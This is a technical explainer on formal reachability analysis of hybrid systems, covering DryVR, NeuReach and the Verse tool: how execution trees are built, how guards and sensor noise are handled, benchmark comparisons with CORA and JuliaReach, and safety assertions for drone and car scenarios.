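Many vehicle models exist only as simulators, with no equations that a tool could read. Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *DryVR*, developed an engine for this situation and tested it on car and engine models built in Simulink, a graphical modelling program. For each mode, DryVR learns how quickly two paths that start close together can separate. The procedure has four steps:

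1. Pick random starting states from the initial set and simulate the mode from each one.
2. For every pair of runs and every recorded time t, divide the distance between the runs at time t by their distance at the start, and take the logarithm.
3. Plot these values against t and find a straight line, γt + ln K, that has no point above it. A linear program does this, and it looks for a low line so that the reachtube stays narrow.
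4. Simulate from a state inside the initial set and enlarge that run by the bound that the line implies.

For two runs τ₁ and τ₂, this bound, the *discrepancy function*, is

|τ₁(t) − τ₂(t)| ≤ |τ₁(0) − τ₂(0)| · K · e^(γt).

Suppose every starting state lies within 0.5 m of the central one, K is 1.2 and γ is 0.1 per second. After 5 seconds the tube has a radius of 0.5 × 1.2 × e^0.5, or about 0.99 m. If the controller steers neighbouring paths towards each other, γ is negative and the tube narrows.

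For the rotating square, the distance between any two states never changes, so K = 1 and γ = 0. The tube keeps a radius of 1.41, the distance from the centre to a corner. After a full turn, the box around it has a half-width of 1.41, compared with 16 when the set is boxed every 45°. DryVR also produces boxes, but it doesn't compute each one from the last, so the wrapping effect doesn't build up while the mode stays the same.

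A single rate γ can be too pessimistic if paths spread briefly and then stay together. DryVR can instead divide the period into intervals and learn a rate for each. It makes the intervals as long as possible while keeping each rate below 2, because in Fan and colleagues' experience higher rates produce very loose tubes. A rate of 2 multiplies the bound on distance by more than 7 per unit of time. The piecewise bound was more precise than the single bound for a model of an engine's fuel control and about as good for the other test systems. The published formula understates the piecewise bound when K is above 1, because it multiplies by K only once, whereas chaining the inequalities for successive intervals gives one factor of K per interval.

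### What the samples guarantee

A line above all the sampled points may still be too low for points that DryVR did not sample. Fan and colleagues limit how common such points can be. Let ε be the largest acceptable share of violations and p the acceptable probability that the learning goes wrong. Their Proposition 3.1 requires at least

k ≥ (1/ε) · ln(1/p)

independent sample points. With probability at least 1 − p, the learned line then fails for less than a share ε of all points, weighted by how likely the sampling is to pick them. For ε = 1% and p = 0.1%, this requires 691 points.

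To prove this, suppose a line fails for more than a fraction ε of the points. The probability that k independent draws all miss those points is at most (1 − ε)^k ≤ e^(−εk), and k was chosen so that e^(−εk) ≤ p.

That argument holds only for a line chosen in advance, but DryVR fits its line to the samples. Standard results for fits with two adjustable parameters correct for this, raising the requirement in the example from 691 points to about 920. The general conclusion still holds, but with a larger k.

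In practice, a bigger problem is that the points aren't independent. Twenty simulations form 190 pairs, and with 10,000 recorded times per pair they give almost two million points, but these all come from just twenty random starting states. To get 691 independent points, DryVR would need a new pair of simulations for each point, or 1,382 simulations in total, while Fan and colleagues recommend 10 to 20.

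Their evidence that so few training runs are enough is experimental. They learned bounds for dozens of modes and checked each bound against 1,000 new simulations. With more than 10 training runs, the bound held at 96% of the test points, and with more than 20, it held at over 99.9%. This is good evidence for the modes they tested, but it doesn't prove that a bound learned for a new mode will hold. The sampling may also rarely pick the corner of the initial set where paths separate fastest.

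Runs can violate the bound and still stay inside the tube. The tube has to be wide enough for the starting states furthest from the central one, so two runs that begin very close together can separate faster than the bound allows without leaving it.

The soundness theorem for the whole procedure guarantees that DryVR's answers of "safe" and "unsafe" are both correct if every learned bound is a true discrepancy function and the simulator reproduces the model's motion exactly. Fan and colleagues note that simulations with proven error bounds would also preserve the guarantee. The section on verdicts discusses how far a "safe" verdict can be trusted when the bounds are only probably correct.

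### NeuReach: predicting the reachable set

NeuReach, which Sun and Mitra introduced in 2022, also needs only a simulator. It trains a neural network to predict the reachable set from a description of the initial set and a time, rather than learning a rate of separation. The training penalizes large predicted sets and sampled states that fall outside the predictions. As with DryVR, the guarantee is statistical. With high probability, the predictions miss only a small share of the states that the sampling could produce.

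NeuReach is slow in Verse because it has to train a neural network for each mode. In 2026, Li and colleagues verified a scenario with two cars in 3.8 seconds using DryVR and 204 seconds using NeuReach. For two drones, the times were 5.7 and 161 seconds. For three cars on an imported road network, they were 41 and 2,003 seconds. NeuReach's reachtubes were looser in this last scenario, so they touched more guards, and the analysis had to explore 49 discrete states, compared with 7 for DryVR.

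These times include training. A trained network can quickly predict reachable sets for other initial sets of the same kind, so NeuReach is more useful when one mode requires many predictions than when each mode occurs only once.

### A neural network controller inside the simulator

The drones' neural network controller runs inside their simulator. At the start of each control period, such a simulator passes the drone's state and reference path to the network. It then holds the resulting command constant while it integrates the equations of motion until the next period. DryVR and NeuReach use only the states that the simulator returns, so they do not need to analyse the network's layers.

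The guarantee remains statistical, however. Tools that compute with the network itself can give stronger guarantees, but they need access to its weights. *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS* (Sasaki et al., 2026) reports on the competition category for neural network control systems, in which CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach were run on 12 benchmarks.

Controllers with abrupt outputs are harder for DryVR. Li and colleagues tested a non-neural position controller that updates its command 100 times a second. When the command varied continuously with the position, the box after one second was 1.21 times as wide as the initial one. When they rounded the command to steps of 0.05, the ratio rose to 3.46. When they kept the continuous command but modelled each update as a jump, the ratio was 105, because Verse approximates the set again at every jump.

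Rounding also violates the soundness theorem's condition that the distance between any two runs be bounded in proportion to the distance between their initial states. Two almost identical states on opposite sides of a rounding threshold receive different commands, so no such bound can hold for every pair. The learned tube may still contain all the runs, but the theorem no longer guarantees this. A neural network that selects one command from a short list would cause the same problem, but one whose output varies smoothly would not.

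### Verse, CORA and JuliaReach on six benchmarks

Li and colleagues compared Verse, using DryVR, with CORA and JuliaReach on six benchmarks from the ARCH competition. To measure precision, they added up the widths of the reachable set along all variables at the end of the run and divided the total by the same sum for the initial set. A lower final-to-initial ratio (F/I) for the same system means a tighter result. Times are in seconds:

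| Benchmark | System | Variables | Verse F/I | CORA F/I | JuliaReach F/I | Verse time | CORA time | JuliaReach time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISSC01 | space station structure | 273 | 1.518 | 0.651 | 0.834 | 10.84 | 23.73 | 42.05 |
| CVDP23 | coupled oscillators | 4 | 1.075 | 0.498 | 1.006 | 0.63 | 296.82 | 8.44 |
| LALO20 | enzyme reactions | 7 | 0.028 | 0.100 | 0.051 | 0.858 | 154.02 | 13.42 |
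| GBX01 | gearbox, with jumps | 4 | 1915.321 | 17.596 | 2.180 | 10.59 | 2.34 | 9.66 |
| LOVO21 | predators and prey, with jumps | 2 | 15.114 | 19.382 | 1.143 | 5.135 | 17.49 | 3.45 |
| SPRE22 | spacecraft rendezvous, with jumps | 4 | 1.357 | 1.431 | 1.104 | 36.14 | 20.98 | 117.16 |

Verse was the fastest tool on all three systems without jumps. Its largest lead was on CVDP23, where it took 0.63 seconds and CORA took 296.82. It was not the fastest on any of the three systems with jumps, and it was the slowest on the gearbox.

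JuliaReach computed a tighter final set than Verse on every benchmark except LALO20, and CORA did so on ISSC01, CVDP23 and GBX01. Li and colleagues name CVDP23 as an example of Verse's advantage in both speed and precision, but the figures there support only the claim about speed. They also report the average set size over the whole run, and by that measure CORA is tighter than Verse on LOVO21 and SPRE22 as well.

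The gearbox is by far the worst case for Verse, whose final set is 1,915 times as wide as the initial one, compared with 17.6 times for CORA and 2.18 times for JuliaReach. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model's frequent impacts, since each impact is a jump at which Verse encloses the set in a box again. They expect star sets to reduce the problem.

The ratios compare sets with different guarantees. JuliaReach's sets include a proven remainder, while the width of DryVR's tubes depends on the sampled runs. Part of Verse's advantage on LALO20 may therefore come from omitting this remainder. The random sampling also makes Verse's results for SPRE22 vary somewhat from run to run.

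All these runs date from an earlier version of the work, and the other tools have changed since. The following table compares their times with those in the two latest competition reports, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2025) and the 2026 report by Geretti and colleagues. For LALO20, the competition times are for the widest of the three initial sets.

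| Benchmark | Tool | Comparison with Verse | ARCH 2025 | ARCH 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVDP23 | JuliaReach | 8.44 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| CVDP23 | CORA | 296.82 | 526 | 571 |
| LALO20 | JuliaReach | 13.42 | 5.1 | 0.9 |
| LALO20 | CORA | 154.02 | 242 | 248 |
| SPRE22 | JuliaReach | 117.16 | 110 | 61 |
| SPRE22 | CORA | 20.98 | 35 | 37 |

JuliaReach's times for CVDP23 and LALO20 are now about the same as Verse's old ones, although the machines and settings differ, so small gaps mean little. JuliaReach's sets also have a stronger guarantee. Verse's remaining advantage over JuliaReach on systems like these is that Verse can work without equations.

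The problems may also differ. In the competition, CVDP23 has a fifth variable, the strength of the coupling between the oscillators, which is an unknown constant between 1 and 3. Geretti and colleagues attribute CORA's long run time to this variable, because they had to split the initial set into 13 parts to handle it. Li and colleagues list only four variables. If they fixed the coupling strength, Verse solved an easier problem than the competition's.

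Verse has no newer competition times on these nonlinear benchmarks. It was one of six tools in the nonlinear category in Geretti and colleagues' 2023 report, but did not compete in that category in 2025 or 2026. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) lists only CORA and JuliaReach as competitors in the 2026 category for linear systems.

The competition's traffic benchmark is closer to the scenarios Verse was built for. A car follows a planned path on a real road layout despite measurement errors and disturbances, and the tools must prove that it hits neither obstacles nor the edge of the road. JuliaReach took 168 seconds in 2025 and 32 in 2026, while CORA took about 150 in both years. However, JuliaReach does not support disturbances that change over time and treats them as unknown constants, so its faster result covers fewer possible drives than CORA's.

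## Following every branch of the decision logic

A reachability engine moves a set of states forward in time while every agent keeps its mode. To cover the agents' decisions as well, Verse's `verify` function alternates between running the engine and applying the jumps. It stores the results in an *execution tree*, which has a branch for each possible sequence of decisions. Each vertex is a pair ⟨S, d⟩, where S is a set of joint states and d is a global mode.

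### Building the tree

In simplified form, the algorithm looks like this:

```
queue = [(X0, d0, 0)]
while queue is not empty:
    take the oldest entry (S, d, t) from queue
    if t has reached the horizon: skip this entry
    S1 = flow(S, d, δ)
    for every jump from d to another mode d2:
        if S1 overlaps the guard G(d, d2):
            add (jump(S1, d, d2), d2, t + δ) to queue
    if some states of S1 can stay in d:
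        add (those states, d, t + δ) to queue
```

Here `flow` is the continuous post, and `jump` is the *discrete post*, which applies the reset to the states of S1 that lie in the guard. The search is *breadth-first*, meaning it finishes all the vertices for one moment before moving to the next.

In this example, two cars are in the first lane of the two-lane road. The rear car drives at 10 m/s and starts between 0 and 2 m. The front car drives at 5 m/s and starts between 24 and 26 m. The gap therefore starts between 22 and 26 m and shrinks by 5 m every second. As before, the rear car changes lane when the gap is between 6 and 8 m. The time step is 1 second, which is much longer than it would be in a real analysis.

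After 1 second the gap is between 17 and 21 m, and after 2 seconds it is between 12 and 16 m. Neither set overlaps the guard, so the tree has a single branch. After 3 seconds the gap is between 7 and 11 m, and the tree splits. In one child the rear car has begun to change lane, and in the other both cars are still cruising. The algorithm then continues from each child in the same way.

Verse saves a more compact tree, with one node per mode change instead of one per time step. According to Verse's *Analysis* documentation, each node includes the agents' modes, their initial states, the start time, the trace up to the next jump, any failed safety checks, and links to its parent and children. To find the decisions that led to a failed check, a user can follow the parent links back to the root.

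The tree for the two drones on the figure-eight tracks has four branches, and Zhu counts eight jumps in it. That fits two jumps per branch, one when a drone leaves its track and one when it returns to cruising on another.

### How to read the published definitions

The two Verse articles describe the order of flow and jump differently. In 2023, Li and colleagues defined the child of ⟨S, d⟩ by

S′ = post_{d′,δ}(post_{d,d′}(S)),

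so the jump comes before the flow. In 2026, Li and colleagues defined it by

S′ = post_{d,d′}(post_{d,δ}(S)),

so the agents flow in the old mode and then jump. Both versions alternate between flow and jumps, and they differ mainly in where they cut the sequence into vertices. A vertex in the 2023 version contains the states at the end of a stretch of flow, while a vertex in the 2026 version contains the states just after a jump.

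The 2023 and 2026 orders differ at time zero. The 2023 order lets an agent jump before it has moved, although both articles define an execution as beginning with a period of flow. The 2026 order fits that definition, but a drone that starts close enough to another to react must fly for one step before reacting.

Neither published version includes the last two lines of the listing above, which keep the states that stay in their mode. Without those lines, a vertex whose set overlaps no guard has no children, and the tree for the two cars would end at the root. The definition of a run has the same gap, as described earlier. The tree must be meant to contain children with the same mode as their parent, because Zhu's method of grouping steps without a jump follows them.

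The definitions also put a full time step between any two jumps. This conflicts with the simultaneous reactions and infinite loops described earlier, in which no time passes between jumps. If every jump took δ seconds, an infinite loop would end at the horizon. In the reading that fits all of this, the agents flow for one step, then make any number of jumps, one agent at a time, and then flow again.

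### Why the tree contains every execution

Li and colleagues (2023) state the soundness result as a proposition about the levels of the tree. If the two post operations are exact, the union of the sets at depth k equals the set of states the system can reach at time kδ. If the operations over-approximate, the union contains that set. Zhu extends the result to the states the system passes through during each step.

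The proof is by induction on the number of steps. At time zero, the system is in some state of the initial set, which the root contains. Now suppose that after k steps the system is in a state x, and that some vertex ⟨S, d⟩ at depth k contains x. The agents flow for δ seconds and arrive at a state x₁, which the continuous post of S contains. There are two cases:

- If no agent jumps, x₁ belongs to the states that stay, so the child with mode d contains it.
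- If an agent jumps and the global mode becomes d′, then x₁ lies in the guard G(d, d′). The computed set contains x₁ too, so it overlaps the guard, and the algorithm creates a child with mode d′. The discrete post puts the state after the reset into this child.

In both cases, a vertex at depth k + 1 contains the new state. Several jumps at the same instant only require repeating the second case.

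Extra states do not invalidate this argument, because they can add children but never remove any. It holds only if the engine's sets contain every reachable state, the guard test detects every overlap, and jumps happen only at the ends of steps. DryVR meets the first condition only with high probability.

### When a set only partly overlaps a guard

After 3 seconds, the rear car in the example is between 30 and 32 m and the front car is between 39 and 41 m. If the two positions are plotted against each other, the possible states form a square. The guard cuts off one corner of it, a triangle with an eighth of the square's area, in which the gap is less than 8 m. An analysis could send any of three sets through the jump:

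| Set that jumps | Rear car (m) | Front car (m) | Gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact triangle | 31 to 32 | 39 to 40 | 7 to 8 |
| The smallest box around the triangle | 31 to 32 | 39 to 40 | 7 to 9 |
| The whole square | 30 to 32 | 39 to 41 | 7 to 11 |

The smallest box containing the triangle has twice its area and includes gaps of up to 9 m, at which no car would change lane. The extra area arises because the guard compares two cars, so its boundary crosses the square diagonally. The guard for returning to cruise, y ≥ 2.5, involves only one variable, so it cuts a box parallel to one of its sides. The part that jumps is therefore also a box and can be represented exactly.

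The states that do not jump form the square without its corner. The smallest box around this shape is the whole square, so a tool that uses boxes cannot remove the states that have just jumped. If the jump is urgent, the cruising branch then contains cars that keep cruising, at least for a while, when their rule requires them to switch.

Li and colleagues write that Verse encloses the guard intersection in a box, as in the middle row of the table. However, Verse's troubleshooting guide describes an infinite loop that can only occur if the whole box jumps. In its example, a vehicle switches to mode N when x is below 40 and to mode M when x is above 50. Suppose the vehicle is in M and its box extends from 38 to 52. If only the part below 40 jumped, the new box would extend from 38 to 40 and could not trigger the switch back to M. But if the whole box jumps to N, it still extends past 50 and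 triggers the switch back to M, where it still extends below 40 and the cycle repeats. The guide suggests moving the boundaries further apart, to 30 and 50, so that the box cannot overlap both guards at once. Jumping with the whole box is sound, but it carries more unreachable states into the new mode.

The guide also explains that Verse continues the tube in the old mode while boxes only partly overlap a guard, and records each box that could jump. Once a box lies entirely inside the guard, every state in it must jump, so the tube in the old mode ends. This makes jumps urgent even though Verse's formal automaton has no invariant to force them. In Zhu's formal version, too, a group of steps in one mode ends when all the children have a new mode.

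Some boxes never fit inside the guard. In the example, the gap has a range of 4 m and the guard is only 2 m wide, so the box overlaps the guard for a while and then leaves it. An early version of Verse's code also stopped looking for jumps at that point. This is harmless here because every possible gap has passed through the guard by then. It could matter if only part of the set enters the guard, for example when two drones pass close enough to react from some starting positions but not from others. The cases with no reaction need a branch in which the drones keep flying as before, but the code creates children only for jumps. Anyone with such a scenario should check that the old tube continues past the guard.

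With short time steps, the rear car's lane change can begin at any moment between 2.8 and 3.6 seconds, depending on the starting positions. The formal algorithm creates a separate child node for each of these times. Verse's code merges them to save work, as seen in a change by the developer crides. It combines the boxes from all the recorded times into one initial box for the agent that jumps, while the other agents start from their boxes at the earliest recorded time.

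As a result, the initial boxes in a node can refer to different moments. If a rear car changes lane at 3.6 seconds, the new node pairs it with the front car's position at 2.8 seconds, which is 4 m too far back. The soundness proof assumes joint states from a single instant, so it does not cover this shortcut. The merged box for the rear car is large and may often make up for the error, but this is not guaranteed.

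### Testing guards at the end of a step or during it

The time step of 1 second causes another problem in the example:

| Time (s) | Gap at that time (m) | Does the set overlap the guard at that time? | Did it overlap the guard during the last step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 to 16 | No | No |
| 3 | 7 to 11 | Yes, for gaps below 8 m | Yes |
| 4 | 2 to 6 | No | Yes |

The cars with a gap between 8 and 11 m at 3 seconds cross the entire guard before the next test. An analysis that tests guards only at the end of each step therefore keeps them cruising, and they reach the front car between 4.6 and 5.2 seconds. If the real controller also checks the gap once a second, at the same moments, this collision can happen. If it checks continuously, the analysis has left out the lane change and reported a collision that the car would have avoided. The analysis could also make the more dangerous error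 of declaring an unsafe scenario safe, if the lane change it left out would have taken the car into an occupied lane.

If guards are tested only at the end of each step, the analysis can miss a jump when a state enters and leaves the guard within one step. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, a state needs 0.4 seconds to cross a 2 m guard, so steps shorter than that are enough here. Published Verse scripts use steps of 0.01 or 0.1 seconds. The risk is greatest for very narrow guards, such as one that requires a clock to equal an exact value.

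Zhu's algorithm tests guards against the *stride*, the set of all states the system passes through during the step, so it detects the missing lane change at 4 seconds. But it then applies the jump to the *frontier*, the set of states at the end of the step, where the gap is between 2 and 6 m and no state satisfies the guard. If the discrete post keeps only the states in the guard, the child is empty and the jump is still lost. If it moves the whole box, the lane change begins at a gap of 6 m or less, although the real car would have begun it at 8 m.

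Zhu's proof is consistent with this, since it shows that each child contains the discrete post of the frontier. The guarantee therefore covers only jumps at the ends of steps, whichever set the guard test uses. To cover jumps at any time, the algorithm would have to apply the jump to the stride. Verse's code seems to do this, since each box it tests covers a whole time interval and it then applies the jump to that same box. The new initial set is larger as a result, because it also covers the agents' movement during the interval.

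### How loose sets create extra branches

Suppose the gap between two cars never falls below 8.2 m, but the computed tube includes gaps down to 7.9 m. The tube then overlaps the guard for a lane change, so the tree gets a branch with a lane change that can never happen. In its new lane, the car may come close to another car and trigger another rule. A small excess in the tube can therefore add a subtree of *spurious* branches. These branches cannot hide a real violation, but they take time to compute and may produce false alarms.

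A set of starting states can also legitimately produce more branches than a single state, because different starting states can trigger different rules. Zhu simulated and verified several scenarios. For two drones on the figure-eight map, simulation produced one jump, while verification produced eight jumps in four branches. For two thermostats, simulation produced 85 jumps and 64 branches, while verification produced 877 jumps and 512 branches. These counts don't show how many of the branches are real and how many are spurious.

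On the imported road network, Li and colleagues explored 7 discrete states with DryVR and 49 with NeuReach. This comparison isolates the effect of NeuReach's looser reachable sets. If DryVR's tubes contain every reachable state, all 42 additional states are spurious.

The NeuReach analysis took 48 times as long. It had 7 times as many discrete states, and NeuReach's training raised the time per state from about 6 to 41 seconds. An engine's speed on a single mode therefore may not predict how long a whole scenario will take.

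### How sensor noise widens the region for a jump

Li and colleagues also ran their three-car scenarios with a sensor whose readings of the other vehicles' positions can be off by up to 0.5 m in either direction. When Verse tests a guard, it enlarges the other vehicles' boxes by 0.5 m on each side. It leaves the boxes for the vehicles' actual positions unchanged because the noise affects only an agent's decisions.

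With this much noise, the rear car in the two-car example can change lane once the true gap shrinks to 8.5 m, as calculated earlier. It must do so by the time the gap reaches 7.5 m, because every possible observation then satisfies the guard. The gap takes 0.2 seconds to shrink by that 1 m, and the rear car travels 2 m in that time. Even if both starting positions were known exactly, the lane change could begin anywhere along a 2 m stretch of road.

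Noise also makes it harder for a box to fit entirely inside a guard. To fit inside this one, the range of possible gaps must be narrower than 2 m without noise and narrower than 1 m with it. Otherwise, the box only partly overlaps the guard until it leaves, and Verse records more possible times for the jump.

On the straight three-lane map, the noisy sensor made the rear car's tube wider but added no branches. The analysis explored 5 discrete states with and without noise, and the time rose from 6.2 to 7.8 seconds. On the imported road network it explored 7 states either way, and the time rose from 41 to 48 seconds.

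The scenario on the curved map is unsafe, and Verse stops at the first violation. With noise, it found one in the first state, so adding noise reduced the number of states from 4 to 1 and the time from 9.2 to 3.5 seconds. A low number of states can therefore mean either that the analysis was precise or that it ended early.

### A controller that jumps at every sample

Repeated jumps can make a set grow very large even when there is only one branch. An example is the position controller that Li and colleagues tested, mentioned in the previous section. It moves a system to the position r = 1:

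ẋ = v
v̇ = −4(x_s − 1) − v

Here x is the position, v is the velocity, and x_s is the position the controller last sampled. The controller takes a sample every 10 ms. The initial position is between 0 and 0.05, and the initial velocity is 0. The analysis covers 1 second in steps of 2 ms.

Such a controller can be written in Verse in two ways. The sampling can be part of the flow, so that the simulator updates x_s and the agent never changes mode. Alternatively, each sample can be a jump. In this version, a clock triggers the jump when it reaches 10 ms, and the reset sets the clock back to zero. The agent also needs two modes to alternate between, because a jump in Verse must change the agent's mode.

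Li and colleagues ran both versions with a continuous command and with one rounded to steps of 0.05. The ratios in the table compare the size of the final set, and the average size over the run, with the size of the initial set:

| Sampling | Command | Jumps | Time (s) | Final-to-initial ratio | Average-to-initial ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the flow | Continuous | 0 | 0.65 | 1.21 | 1.52 |
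| As jumps | Continuous | 124 | 10.33 | 105.02 | 38.55 |
| In the flow | Rounded | 0 | 0.62 | 3.46 | 3.09 |
| As jumps | Rounded | 124 | 10.00 | 127.55 | 46.32 |

With the continuous command, writing the samples as jumps instead of putting the sampling in the flow made the final set 87 times as large, and the analysis took 16 times as long. The widths of the final set in position and velocity add up to about 5.3 with jumps, compared with 0.06 with sampling in the flow. The larger set is useless for a system that is supposed to settle at position 1.

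The growth comes from boxing the set again at every jump, as with the rotating square. The enlargements compound to a factor of 87 over 124 jumps, or about 3.7% per jump if all jumps contribute equally.

A controller that samples every 10 ms should make only about 100 jumps in one second, not 124. The extra jumps are consistent with how Verse's code handles partial overlaps. The clock reaches 10 ms at the end of the fifth 2 ms step. The box for this step covers clock values from 8 to 10 ms, so it touches the guard, and the next node starts from the beginning of the step. Each period then lasts 8 ms instead of 10, which gives exactly 124 jumps, at 8, 16, and so on up to 992 ms. If this explanation is right, the analysed controller samples 25% more often than the intended one.

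With the continuous command, the flow version is linear, so its equations can be solved exactly. The true ratio is about 1.25, so Verse's set, with a ratio of 1.21, is slightly too small. This could be because DryVR relies on sampled runs, or because Li and colleagues measured the final set differently.

Even with the rounded command, which is harder for DryVR, the flow version's final set is 37 times smaller than the jump version's. Li and colleagues therefore recommend putting the sampling inside the flow unless one needs to reason about the sampling times themselves.

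## Checking safety and judging the verdict

The execution tree covers every state the agents can reach and usually some unreachable ones. Verse decides whether a scenario is safe by comparing the sets in the tree with conditions the user writes as Python `assert` statements.

### Writing safety conditions as assertions

An assertion describes what must hold, so the unsafe set consists of the states in which it fails. For a scenario with three drones, Li and colleagues wrote two assertions, which look like this in simplified form:

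```python
assert not (40 < ego.x < 50 and -5 < ego.y < 5
            and -10 < ego.z < -6), "Unsafe Region"
assert not any(-1 < ego.x - other.x < 1 and
               -1 < ego.y - other.y < 1 and
               -1 < ego.z - other.z < 1
               for other in others), "Safe Separation"
```

"Unsafe Region" fails if the drone enters a box 10 m long, 10 m wide and 4 m high. "Safe Separation" fails if another drone is less than 1 m away along all three axes at once. This test catches every pair of drones less than 1 m apart, but it may also fail drones up to 1.7 m apart diagonally. The label shows the user which condition failed.

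These distances are between points, because the model gives each agent a position but no size. Two 4.5 m cars, one directly behind the other, collide well before their centres are 1 m apart, so the threshold has to include the size of the vehicles. An assertion also covers only pairs that include `ego`, the agent whose code contains the assertion. If only one of three drones has the separation assertion, the distance between the other two is not checked.

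Safety conditions can depend on the mode and on how long the system has been in it. Fan and colleagues checked an engine whose air-fuel ratio must be between 14.6 and 14.8 after 4 seconds in normal mode, and between 12.4 and 12.6 after 4 seconds in power-up mode.

Boxes reduce the separation test to simple arithmetic. Two drones are safely separated if their boxes are at least 1 m apart along at least one axis. Otherwise, the boxes contain a pair of positions that violates the assertion.

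### Same time interval, same branch

Two agents' paths can cross in space without the agents meeting. Suppose a red drone flies east at 5 m/s along y = 0, starting between x = 0 and 2 m. At the same height, a blue drone flies north at 5 m/s along x = 20, starting between y = −40 and −38 m. Both fly through the point (20, 0), so their reachtubes overlap if one ignores time. But the red drone can be within 1 m of that point only between 3.4 and 4.2 seconds, and the blue drone only between 7.4 and 8.2 seconds, so they never come within 1 m of each other and the assertion never fails.

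The test must therefore compare boxes for the same time interval, and those boxes must cover the whole interval, not just its end. If two drones fly toward each other at a combined 30 m/s, their relative position changes by 3 m in 0.1 seconds. The unsafe range along that axis is only 2 m wide, so testing only once every 0.1 seconds could miss a collision.

Published descriptions of Verse differ on what each vertex, or node, contains. Li and colleagues wrote in 2026 that Verse checks safety at each new vertex, but they define a vertex as containing only the states just after a jump. Read literally, this check leaves out the motion between jumps. Zhu's nodes also store the stride, which includes that motion, so a safety test needs to check the stride.

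The boxes being compared must also come from the same branch. When the two drones on the figure-eight tracks meet on the middle track, the red drone moves down in one branch and the blue drone moves down in another. If a safety check compared the red drone's box from the first branch with the blue drone's box from the second, it would place both drones on the bottom track and report a collision that occurs in neither branch.

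Because Verse merges jump times, as described in the previous section, a separation test in a merged node may compare positions that the cars never occupy at the same time.

### What an overlap proves

If no computed set overlaps the unsafe set, the model is safe up to the horizon. An overlap may be a real violation or a false alarm.

*A Cegar-centric Bounded Reachability Analysis for Compositional Affine Hybrid Systems* (Kundu, Sarkar and Ray, 2025) presents an algorithm that returns either "safe" or "unknown". It lists the sequences of mode changes that could lead to the unsafe mode and computes the reachable sets along each one. If the sets along any sequence touch the unsafe states, the answer is "unknown"; otherwise, the system is safe within the bound.

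When a system's variables change at constant rates, a tool can use linear constraints to determine exactly whether a run can follow a given sequence. Kundu and colleagues study systems whose rates depend on the state. The constraints for these systems contain functions such as exponentials, and no algorithm can solve all constraints of this kind.

An overlap proves a violation if the entire computed set at some moment lies inside the unsafe set and contains at least one state that the system really reaches. DryVR returns "unsafe" when the entire set lies inside the unsafe set. Fan and colleagues could rely on this test because their modes change within fixed time windows, so every branch contains real runs. In Verse, jumps depend on the agents' positions, so a branch may be spurious, meaning that it contains no real runs. In that case, the test doesn't prove a violation.

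### From an overlap to an answer

After an overlap, an analyst can proceed as follows:

1. Extract the branch that leads to the failed node, and note the decisions, the time interval and the assertion that failed.
2. Simulate from points in the initial set. A run that violates the assertion proves that the model is unsafe.
3. If no run does, make the sets tighter by splitting the initial set, shortening the time step or using a more precise engine.
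4. Run the analysis again, and repeat until every part of the initial set is safe or a simulation finds a violation.

The extracted branch helps choose which starting points to test. For example, if a car fails after changing lanes late, starting positions that delay the lane change are worth testing. Random points work well only when violations are common. If 1% of the initial set leads to a violation, 300 random runs have a 5% chance of finding none. If only one starting state in a million leads to a violation, 300 runs will almost certainly miss it.

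Splitting helps because a smaller initial set gives a narrower tube. Suppose a drone's starting height is uncertain by 0.5 m either way, and the run from the middle height clears a forbidden region by 0.8 m. With the bound from the earlier DryVR example, the tube extends 0.99 m to each side after 5 seconds, so it overlaps the region. If the range of heights is split in half, each half extends only 0.25 m from its own middle, and its tube extends 0.49 m. If the paths stay parallel, the middle run of the closer half clears the region by 0.55 m, so both halves are safe and the original overlap was a false alarm.

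The computation needed for splitting rises quickly with the number of variables split. Two drones have twelve continuous variables between them, and halving the range of each would produce 4,096 initial sets. Splitting only the variables that matter for the failed assertion takes less computation. A split can be useful even when the scenario is unsafe, because it may show which starting states are still safe.

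A shorter step helps when the boxes are long only because the agents move during the interval. Suppose two drones fly in line at 30 m/s, exactly 3.5 m apart. In 0.1 seconds each one covers 3 m, so their boxes are only 0.5 m apart and the test fails. With a step of 0.01 seconds, the boxes are 3.2 m apart and the test succeeds. But shorter steps may reduce precision if the engine boxes the set at every step, as the rotating square showed.

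Fan and colleagues automated most of this procedure. DryVR first tries some random runs and returns "unsafe" if one of them fails. Otherwise it computes the tubes, and where the result is unclear, it splits the initial set or the time windows for the mode changes. They report these results for their traffic scenarios, in which car A overtakes car B or merges behind it:

| Scenario | Starting positions along the road | Refinements | Verdict | Time (s) |
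|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | A: −1 to 1, B: 14 to 16 | 4 | Safe | 208.4 |
| Overtaking | A: −1 to 1, B: 4 to 6.5 | 5 | Unsafe | 152.5 |
| Merging | B: −2 to 2 | 0 | Safe | 55.0 |
| Merging | B: 2 to 10 | – | Unsafe | 38.7 |
| Overtaking, with car C ahead of B | A: −3 to 3, B: 14 to 23, C: 36 to 45 | 4 | Safe | 197.6 |
| Overtaking, with car C ahead of B | A: −3 to 3, B: 14 to 15, C: 16 to 20 | – | Unsafe | 21.3 |

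The dashes probably mark the cases in which a random run failed before DryVR computed any tubes. The random runs must have missed the violation in the unsafe two-car overtaking scenario, since DryVR then refined the sets five times.

If the bounds are correct, repeated splitting makes DryVR's tubes as narrow as necessary, so it eventually proves safety when the system always keeps some minimum distance from the unsafe set. Refinement may never end if the system comes arbitrarily close to the unsafe set without entering it, because every tube around the closest runs will overlap the set, however narrow the tube is.

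### A drone that descends into a forbidden region

The two assertions above come from a scenario with three drones in straight corridors stacked vertically. One drone, shown in red, avoids others by moving up or down. The other two fly at constant speed and don't react. Li and colleagues had first proved the scenario safe with only one of those two, with a minimum separation of 1 m. They then added the third drone and the forbidden region.

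In the new analysis, the red drone enters the region if it moves down but not if it moves up. "Safe Separation" holds in both branches. A designer could therefore keep the drone from moving down near the region. That would remove one of its two ways to avoid traffic, so the changed scenario needs another analysis.

A simulation would show whether the violation is real. If the lower corridor runs straight through the unsafe region, every run in the downward branch enters it, so simulating one of those runs is enough to confirm the violation. If the computed set only touches the edge of the region, the violation may be a false alarm.

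### The same cars on a curved road

Li and colleagues also ran a scenario with three cars on two maps. A red car changes lanes to avoid slower traffic, and two others drive at constant speed. On three straight lanes, the cars always stay at least 1 m apart. Changing one line of the script replaces the map with three curved lanes, and the analysis then finds a possible violation of this separation after the red car merges left.

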